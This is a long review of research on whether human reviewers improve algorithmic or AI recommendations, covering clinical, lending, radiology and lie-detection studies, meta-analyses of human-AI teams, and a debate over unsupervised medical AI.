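Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, who had come to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard tool, estimates a patient's risk using nine facts: four measurements of the blood and circulation, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. It leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely. Hospital records may leave them out too, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

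The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes. In the table, sensitivity is the share of those patients each rule would admit, and specificity is the share of the other patients it would send home.

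| Who decides | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score, admit above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score, admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score, admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score, admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. The physicians had decided correctly in 42 of these and incorrectly in 2 (p < 0.001). They were using information that no algorithm could get from the nine inputs.

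The result does not show that physicians make better decisions than the score. With its most accurate cutoff, the score was right 24 percentage points more often than physicians, but accuracy is a poor measure here because that cutoff would send home 27% of the patients who needed admission. The guidelines' cutoff, which admits patients who score above 1, is a fairer comparison. It would have sent home about 190 more patients who didn't need admission than physicians did, and about 15 more who did need it. Using the score is then better unless sending home a patient who needs admission is more than about 12 times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. That ratio is rough because I calculated it from rounded published percentages, and some hospitals might well put it higher.

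A negative result would have been just as easy to misread. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, the p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A hospital with fewer records might have concluded that its physicians added nothing.

The physicians' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure that they might never have had if sent home, which makes the decision to admit look right. The researchers note that other specialists decide on these procedures, and that many mistaken discharges show up as readmissions. This reduces the problem, but it may still affect some of the 42 pairs.

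A follow-up on the same patients suggests that the additional information improved predictions only slightly on average. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the patients into seven groups that no simple decision tree could usefully divide further, then used the physicians' decisions to refine the predictions within each group. On 724 patients held back for testing, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, about 6%, which was too small a difference to rule out chance.

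They also considered letting physicians decide only for some groups. One such policy used the physician's judgment in one group and a fixed rule in the other six. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who didn't, while physicians admitted about 76% of those who didn't. But in the full sample, a rule that admits everyone with a score above 2, with no physician involved, admits about 97% of the patients who need it and about 57% of those who don't.

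### Measuring how much each side adds

The p-value measures the strength of evidence that reviewers have additional information, but not how useful that information is. An organisation can estimate the marginal value of the reviewers' decisions as Guo and colleagues do, by fitting two models to past cases. One predicts the outcome from the AI's recommendation alone, and the other from both the recommendation and the human's decision. For each case, the analyst works out the best action under each model and records how well it would have turned out. The average difference between the two models' results is the marginal value of the human's decisions. Replacing the first model with one that uses only the human's decision gives the marginal value of the AI's recommendations.

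The method assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. It therefore misses facts that a reviewer knows but ignores.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six facts about a house, two of them disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI model used all six facts and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Measured by squared error, the six-fact model offered about three-quarters more value beyond what people's own guesses contained than the four-fact model did.

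People then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Their average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the six-fact model and 6.0 with the other, although the six-fact model could have helped much more. The reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points when the screen highlighted the facts through which the model added most to what people already knew.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, so human review lost more than half of the predictions' information value.

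A study of chest X-rays was more favourable to human judgment. Guo and colleagues compared five AI models with reports that radiologists had written in ordinary hospital care. They judged both against blood tests for heart problems, which, unlike the verdict of a panel of radiologists, don't depend on how radiologists read images. For all five models, the reports contained information that the model's output lacked, and vice versa. Some of the reports' value may come from what the radiologists knew about the patients besides the image.

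### What an explanation can add

Many systems show an explanation with each recommendation, for example by highlighting the words or measurements that most affected it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) extend the same approach to these explanations. They prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information. Such an explanation can help only because real people don't fully use the information they have.

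They therefore measure three things. The theoretic value is how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the facts of each case, compared with knowing only the overall odds. The human-complementary value is the part of that possible gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much people's decisions improve in an experiment that gives some of them the explanation. If either of the first two is close to zero, there is little reason to run the experiment.

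In one reanalysed experiment, people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Much of the benefit therefore may not have come from the content of the explanation. In another, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The framework would have predicted this, since most of the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments lacked.

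These calculations assume that the analyst knows everything the human knows. To test this assumption, Guo and colleagues compare the best decisions possible using the system's inputs alone with the best possible using those inputs and the human's past decisions. If adding the past decisions improves the result, the human has information the system lacks, so this check serves the same purpose as the swapping test. With images or text, the models can easily memorise individual cases, so the analyst has to group similar cases and test the results on held-back data.

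### When outcomes are missing

The swapping example assumed that the lender granted every loan. In practice, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would skip a hearing unless the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long called it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

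The swapping test cannot be run on ordinary loan records because of selective labels. Only pairs in which the underwriter approved one applicant and refused the other are informative, and in every such pair the refused applicant's repayment outcome is missing.

Using the repayment rate of approved applicants to estimate that of refused applicants with the same file assumes that the underwriter had no useful information outside the file. Whether they did is what the test is supposed to find out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a related objection to standard statistical corrections. Those corrections also require every type of case to have some chance of a known outcome, but underwriters never approve applicants they all consider hopeless, so those outcomes remain unknown.

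One remedy uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to two loan officers, 1,000 each. The lenient officer approves 900. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 50 default. To test the software at the strict officer's approval rate, the bank takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 that the software rates riskiest. If 35 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the software chose better than the strict officer. If 65 defaulted, the strict officer's judgment added something beyond the software's ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because the lenient officer had already removed 100 applicants, perhaps after phone calls. It also can't show how the software would do if it approved more than 900.

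Another remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company that had this problem. Repayment records showed who was right when the loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no records for loans that only the AI would have approved.

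Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the software would refuse 100 whom the officers approved. Of these, 30 defaulted and 70 repaid, so the software would make 40 fewer right decisions than the officers. It would also approve 60 whom the officers refused. If all 60 would have defaulted, the software ends up 100 right decisions behind, and if all 60 would have repaid, it ends up 20 ahead, so the bank can't tell whether the software or the officers did better. If the software had approved only 30 of the refused applicants, it would be between 10 and 70 behind, and the bank would know that its officers did better.

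The uncertainty thus depends on how often the software approves people whom the officers refused. Data from two groups of officers who approve different people can narrow the range, as can further assumptions, though these need care. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to estimate such ranges while allowing for unrecorded facts that influenced the decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts. That assumption would be false if a reviewer had useful additional information.

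The most direct remedy is to obtain a reference standard for every case, or for a random sample that includes refusals. A lender can approve some applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses in order to get the data. A hospital can give everyone in a study the definitive test, if it is safe and affordable. This isn't possible when a treatment decision prevents anyone from learning whether the patient would have recovered otherwise. For such patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, and evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes. The estimates are imperfect and may favour reviewers who think like the experts.

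### When the decision changes the outcome

Even full records aren't enough to tell whether the reviewer had information the system lacked if the reviewer's decision affects the outcome. An adviser who sends a student to a tutor is trying to improve the student's grades, not predict them. If tutored students get better grades than untutored students with the same data, the adviser may have known whom tutoring would help, or tutoring may help everyone.

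Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes aren't enough to settle this, because different causal explanations can produce the same records. Even the direction of a correlation can mislead. For example, if advisers give extra help to students with a family emergency that isn't in the software's data, the help may be correlated with worse grades even though it benefits those students.

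The researchers adapted the swapping test to the Georgia State advisers, who had recorded 5,269 meetings and chosen from a list of 20 possible interventions. Five interventions were related to later grades or to staying enrolled in ways the software's data couldn't explain. With that many interventions to test, one or two might pass by luck. The researchers estimate that two out of three interventions the advisers made were plausibly based on additional information, but passing the test is necessary, not sufficient, to show this. So they also read the advisers' 1,888 written comments, which showed advisers responding to money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that the software's data didn't include.

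## Trials in which the reviewer sees the same case as the system

A reviewer with no additional information can improve on an AI's recommendations only by reading the same case better than the AI. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with an AI, and in many, the person and the AI have the same image, text or list of facts.

### The average across 420 papers

The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

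People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On the test above, these differences would be 5.3 points and 3.5 points. The second comparison comes from only 54 experiments.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular review stage. Over 90% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the average of −0.35 shrank to −0.20. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies get published only if they succeed.

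The meta-analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and leaves out credit scores and simple classifiers. It includes tasks like writing and measures performance by speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so many of its "combinations" do not involve reviewing a recommendation.

AI agents did nearly all the work. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. In samples, a second agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers. The researchers checked equally small samples themselves, and they acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors.

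They also looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better results. AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, and when it explained its answers. Combinations did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These findings are exploratory because the researchers tested each feature separately, although the features overlap, and didn't correct for the number of tests. The features they report don't include whether the person and the AI had the same information, so the averages can't show how much that matters.

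### Who is better alone

The same team's 2024 analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers older systems but is closer to human review, because in more than 95% of them a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by a *g* of 0.23. For tasks with a fixed set of options, the gap was 0.27.

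When people did better than the AI on their own, the combination of the two outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better on its own, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). This may be because people who were good at the task were also good at judging when to follow the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People and the AI judged the same hotel reviews or bird photographs, though some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of item.

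| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were barely better than chance with the hotel reviews and had little basis for deciding which recommendations to reject, but they could often see when the AI had made a mistake with the birds.

The experiments may underestimate how well reviewers could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

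Combinations with such feedback slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and combinations without it did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may help people only if they can find out when it is misleading.

But only 24 effects had both feedback and explanations, and none of the experiments directly compared participants with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Many real reviewers would be hard to train this way. Underwriters, for example, get no feedback on the applicants they refuse and wait months or years for feedback on the others.

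### Thirteen clinicians and 100 ears

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul the same 100 photographs of the inside of patients' ears that the AI used. For each image, the clinicians chose between chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum), and neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again in a different order, this time with the AI's answer on the screen but no confidence score or explanation.

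The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. The table shows the clinicians' results. A "rejection" is a case in which the clinician's first and final diagnoses both differed from the AI's. The last row, calculated from the published counts, is a range because those counts aren't enough to classify every case.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
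| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Rejections | 26 of 76 disagreements | 30 of 187 | 48 of 236 |
| Clinician right after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
| AI right on the rejected cases | 13–15 of 26 | 10–16 of 30 | 33–40 of 48 |

Yi and colleagues emphasise the improvement over unaided diagnosis, which was large in every group. Across all 1,300 diagnoses, clinicians corrected 384 of their own earlier errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. Their final diagnoses were right 90.1% of the time, but they would have been right 95% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

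On the 104 cases in which clinicians rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33 times and the AI was right between 64 and 69 times. Most of that difference comes from the junior residents. By rejecting recommendations, the professors lost only a few right answers, and the senior residents gained about as many as they lost. It is odd, then, that the professors' final accuracy was more than five points below the AI's.

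The explanation is in the cases where the first diagnosis had agreed with the AI's. On 33 of these, the clinician was right the first time but gave a wrong answer three months later, with the AI's right answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice. They are probably correct, but a hospital that used these clinicians as reviewers would still get the wrong diagnoses. The professors gave 16 fewer right answers than the AI, and these cases account for 12 to 14 of that difference. In all, the clinicians corrected 33 to 38 of the AI's errors and replaced 97 to 102 of its right answers with wrong ones.

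The clinicians also looked for four other conditions. On three of them, they were already nearly as accurate as the AI, and with its help every group came within about a point of its accuracy. For attic retraction, in which part of the eardrum is pulled inward, senior residents scored 96.6% alone and 99.0% with the AI, compared with 98.0% for the AI alone. With 100 images, a one-point difference could easily be chance. On the fourth condition, myringitis (inflammation of the eardrum), the AI was right 94% of the time. The three groups scored 75.4% to 87.6% alone and 88.4% to 91.7% with the AI, so review again left accuracy below the AI's.

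Some features of the study favour the AI. Two ear specialists labelled every image, and the researchers kept only the images on which they agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones. The AI's training images were labelled in the same way, so it was trained to match the standard used to score it. The clinicians had a minute for each image but spent a median of three seconds. They also couldn't move the camera or ask about symptoms, which they could do with a patient.

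### Monitors with the same nine facts

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people can catch a model's worst errors. Their 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each high-school student, participants saw the same nine facts that a statistical model had used, including family background, favourite subject and the number of friends not going to college.

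Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from this model or from an earlier human participant. The researchers had selected the two sets of recommendations so that they never differed by more than two percentiles. They assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the recommendations and 184 to a group that could change them. They paid both groups more for accurate predictions and told neither group how well it was doing.

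Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time. Their average error was slightly higher than that of participants who couldn't, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the others. The researchers conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

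If the model already makes the best use of the nine facts, people with the same facts could not have spotted its largest errors. A reviewer who could call the school might have spotted some of them. A teacher might also have interpreted the nine facts better than these participants, most of whom probably knew little about American schools.

Being able to change recommendations made the model more popular. Participants chose the model over the human adviser 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation, and this share was 7 percentage points higher when they could change it. An organisation that wants its staff to accept an algorithm might think this increase worth losing 0.6 percentiles of accuracy.

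### A lie detector that was given the answers

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people read short accounts of events, such as a car accident or an operation, and judged whether each was true. Next to each account was an AI's verdict, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. About half of the participants saw verdicts from an AI that was right 89% of the time, and the others saw verdicts from one that was right 54% of the time.

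The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. The better AI scored 0.90, and the people advised by it scored 0.76. The researchers call these figures accuracy in the paper's discussion, but they aren't percentages of right answers. The weaker AI scored 0.54, and the people advised by it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

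Participants resisted verdicts of lying more than verdicts of truth. When the AI classified an account as a lie, they moved its rating an average of 19 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale. When it classified an account as true, they moved the rating only 5 points towards "lie". They also moved further from confident verdicts than from less confident ones. Some of this is expected, because anyone who rates an account near the middle of the scale will be far from an extreme verdict. But the total size of the changes grew with the AI's confidence only for verdicts of lying, so the scale can't fully explain the pattern. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and dislike accusing them without strong grounds.

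Participants did not really have the same information as the AI. The researchers simulated the AI by taking the true answers and making some of them wrong, whereas participants had only the text. It may be impossible to detect lies from these texts with anything like 89% accuracy. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues cite, algorithms that read transcripts were right 69% to 77% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how people treat good advice whose basis they can't see. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

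### Doctors with a chatbot

In most studies of doctors and language models, the doctor isn't reviewing a recommendation, though these studies get cited as evidence about human review. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known of them, reports a randomised trial from late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

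Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. In an exploratory analysis of three runs, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated advantage over doctors without GPT-4 was 16 points, with a wide confidence interval from 2 to 30.

The doctors and GPT-4 had the same written cases, but the doctors could also look things up. The researchers refined GPT-4's prompt over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own. More importantly, the doctors never saw the answers that scored 92%. They had a chat window where they could ask GPT-4 anything. The gap between 76% and 92% may therefore be due to poor questions as much as to rejected advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of the explanations the researchers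 offered.

A British replication found an even wider gap between doctors using a model and the model alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, Healy and colleagues gave 22 doctors four written cases, two with access to a language model and two without. The doctors scored 73.7% with the model and 66.3% with conventional resources. Their score with the model was still 21.3 percentage points below the model's own, which puts the model at about 95%.

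The logs show that doctors put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model, so for the others they had no answer from it to reject. Healy and colleagues conclude that the doctors' failure to use the model contributed to the gap, and they recommend making its use the default. An organisation that shows reviewers a recommendation for every case already does this, so it shouldn't expect a loss of 21 points. It needs to know how often doctors overturn a right answer once they have seen it, which neither trial measured.

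In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made treatment and testing decisions with or without GPT-4 for five written cases that revealed information in stages. Both groups had the same cases and reference tools. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. This result doesn't show whether doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

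Doctors' judgments can also be useful even when an AI has read the same text. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which pooling the answers of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making different errors. Berger and colleagues similarly note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has well-documented gains. In the pooled diagnoses, no single doctor could overrule everyone else. A hospital with enough doctors available might therefore get more from their independent opinions than from having one of them review the AI's, though gathering several opinions on each patient costs more.

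### The argument against physician oversight

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that doctors who supervise AI may soon make care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They claim that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than doctors alone, they argue, it will also be better than doctors and AI together. They expect AI to be ready to work without supervision in some, perhaps many, areas of medicine by 2030.

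Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence that AI is better than doctors:

- Physician judges preferred AMIE, a Google system, to doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated how it drew out patients' complaints favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
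- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, at 19% lower cost. The doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Under standard care it took more than 56.

All of these trials compare AI with doctors, and none tests a doctor who reviews the AI's answer. Several also let the AI and the doctors work from different information. AMIE and the doctors each questioned the simulated patients themselves, so a better interviewer would end up with more facts. This may be a good reason to let AI conduct interviews, but it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor then read the transcript.

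The claim that oversight does harm depends mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. Only about 20 of its 106 experiments were medical. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), a review of 52 studies in clinical settings that the essay also cites, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians did better when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they made their own diagnosis first. The review identifies seniority and the timing of the AI's output as the factors that matter, and neither concerns what the clinicians knew about the patient.

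Emanuel and colleagues offer two reasons why a doctor's review would make an AI's decisions less accurate. The first is that people, especially highly trained experts, often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The ear study fits this to some extent. The professors rejected 34% of the recommendations they disagreed with, compared with 16% for the senior residents, and ended up less accurate. The second reason is that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, as researchers have already observed among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If so, the gap between AI and its reviewers will widen, and reviewers will need to be increasingly selective about what they override.

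*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of its evidence, like most of the wider literature, comes from simulated cases, and that such results don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. It also acknowledges that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with atypical features, and that language models still behave unpredictably under some tests. Results from different studies are also harder to pool than the essay suggests. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

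Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check the studies it cites, but they are relevant to the authors' forecast for 2030.

The main American medical associations disagree with the essay. The American College of Physicians says that AI should not replace doctors' decision-making, and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His doubt is about what patients will accept, and it could be right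 even if the AI were more accurate. Epocrates also notes the practical obstacle that payment, regulation and liability are all designed around a supervising human.

The essay's comparison with chess shows where its argument is weakest. Computers overtook the best players and, by 2017, the best teams of people and computers. But a chess player and a program see the same board, so the player can't know about a piece the program has missed. A doctor can examine the patient, notice that the history on file is wrong, or learn that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. The experiments in which doctors made a stronger AI's results worse mostly gave them no chance to do any of this. They are good evidence against having a doctor reread an image or written case that a better AI has already read, but much weaker evidence about a doctor who has met the patient.

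## Radiologists given clinical histories the system lacks

Radiologists seldom meet their patients, but they usually get a note from the doctor who ordered the scan, along with vital signs and laboratory results. This clinical history, which an AI that reads only the image lacks, can settle what the image leaves uncertain. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but blood and cancer become more likely without one.

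*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much clinical histories help radiologists, and whether radiologists who have them can also use an AI well.

### Four versions of the same case

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The histories ranged from detailed accounts to little more than the word "Trauma".

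The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. It doesn't use clinical histories, partly because American privacy rules require someone to check such text by hand before researchers can train on it. The radiologists knew it used only the X-ray, and studied 50 examples of its predictions before they started.

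The experiment had three versions:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

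The repeated readings show how the AI's prediction changed a particular radiologist's opinion of a particular patient.

For each condition, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (problems with the heart and the middle of the chest). Five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai provided the reference standard by reading every X-ray together with the history. A patient counted as having a condition if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

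### The history helped and the AI did not

The researchers first compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the measure used in the lie-detection experiment. Here it measures how well the AI or a radiologist ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading, made with the history but without the AI, scored 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

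AUC depends only on how the AI ranks patients, so an AI that halved all its probabilities would have the same AUC. To judge the probabilities, the researchers measured how far each was from the reference standard, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. A radiologist who gives a patient without the condition a 20% chance of having it is off by 0.20. The averages below follow from the published estimates.

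| What the radiologist saw | Average distance from the standard |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 0.221 |

The history reduced the distance by 4.0%, a small gain but larger than chance would easily explain. The AI's effect was indistinguishable from zero, although the radiologists did take its predictions into account. When they could see a prediction, their probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer. Some of them could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no detectable difference.

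The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. For example, if a radiologist is undecided about a healthy patient, an AI prediction of a 2% chance of disease will move the radiologist towards the right answer. But if the radiologist had already put the chance at 5%, a prediction of 40% can only move them away from it. In line with this, the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that a condition was absent.

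People who used information perfectly would not get worse on average in any of these groups, because they could ignore a prediction that added no new information. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes the radiologists were making.

### Counting one shadow twice

The mistakes are easiest to see in odds. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

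Now suppose the AI has picked up the same shadow and nothing else, so it also predicts 40%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will multiply the odds by six again, getting 36 to 9, or 80%.

Double-counting can also move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI detects the shadow and also a reassuring detail that the radiologist missed, one that is half as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The AI's odds are then 3 to 9, or 25%. The radiologist should lower their estimate from 40% to 25%, because the reassuring detail is the only new information. But only 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the AI's prediction, taken on its own, looks like evidence for the disease that triples the odds. A radiologist who triples their own odds of 6 to 9 gets 18 to 9, or 67%.

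The second mistake is to give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe both with one equation, here written in odds:

final odds = (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^*d* × (factor from the AI)^*b*

If a radiologist uses the AI perfectly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the factor reflects only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading (one half in the example). If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist under-weights the AI. If the factor isn't adjusted for the overlap (three in the example), the radiologist counts the shared information twice.

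The researchers fitted this equation to 11,420 pairs of readings. In each pair, the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than two versions in which they allow for it. In that version, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by about 1.8.

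The next table shows the effect of each mistake in the example with the reassuring detail. It uses 0.26 for *b* where the radiologist under-weights the AI and keeps *d* at 1.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction of 25% | Final probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Uses it perfectly | 25% |
| Under-weights it | 36% |
| Double-counts the shadow | 67% |
| Under-weights it and double-counts the shadow | 47% |

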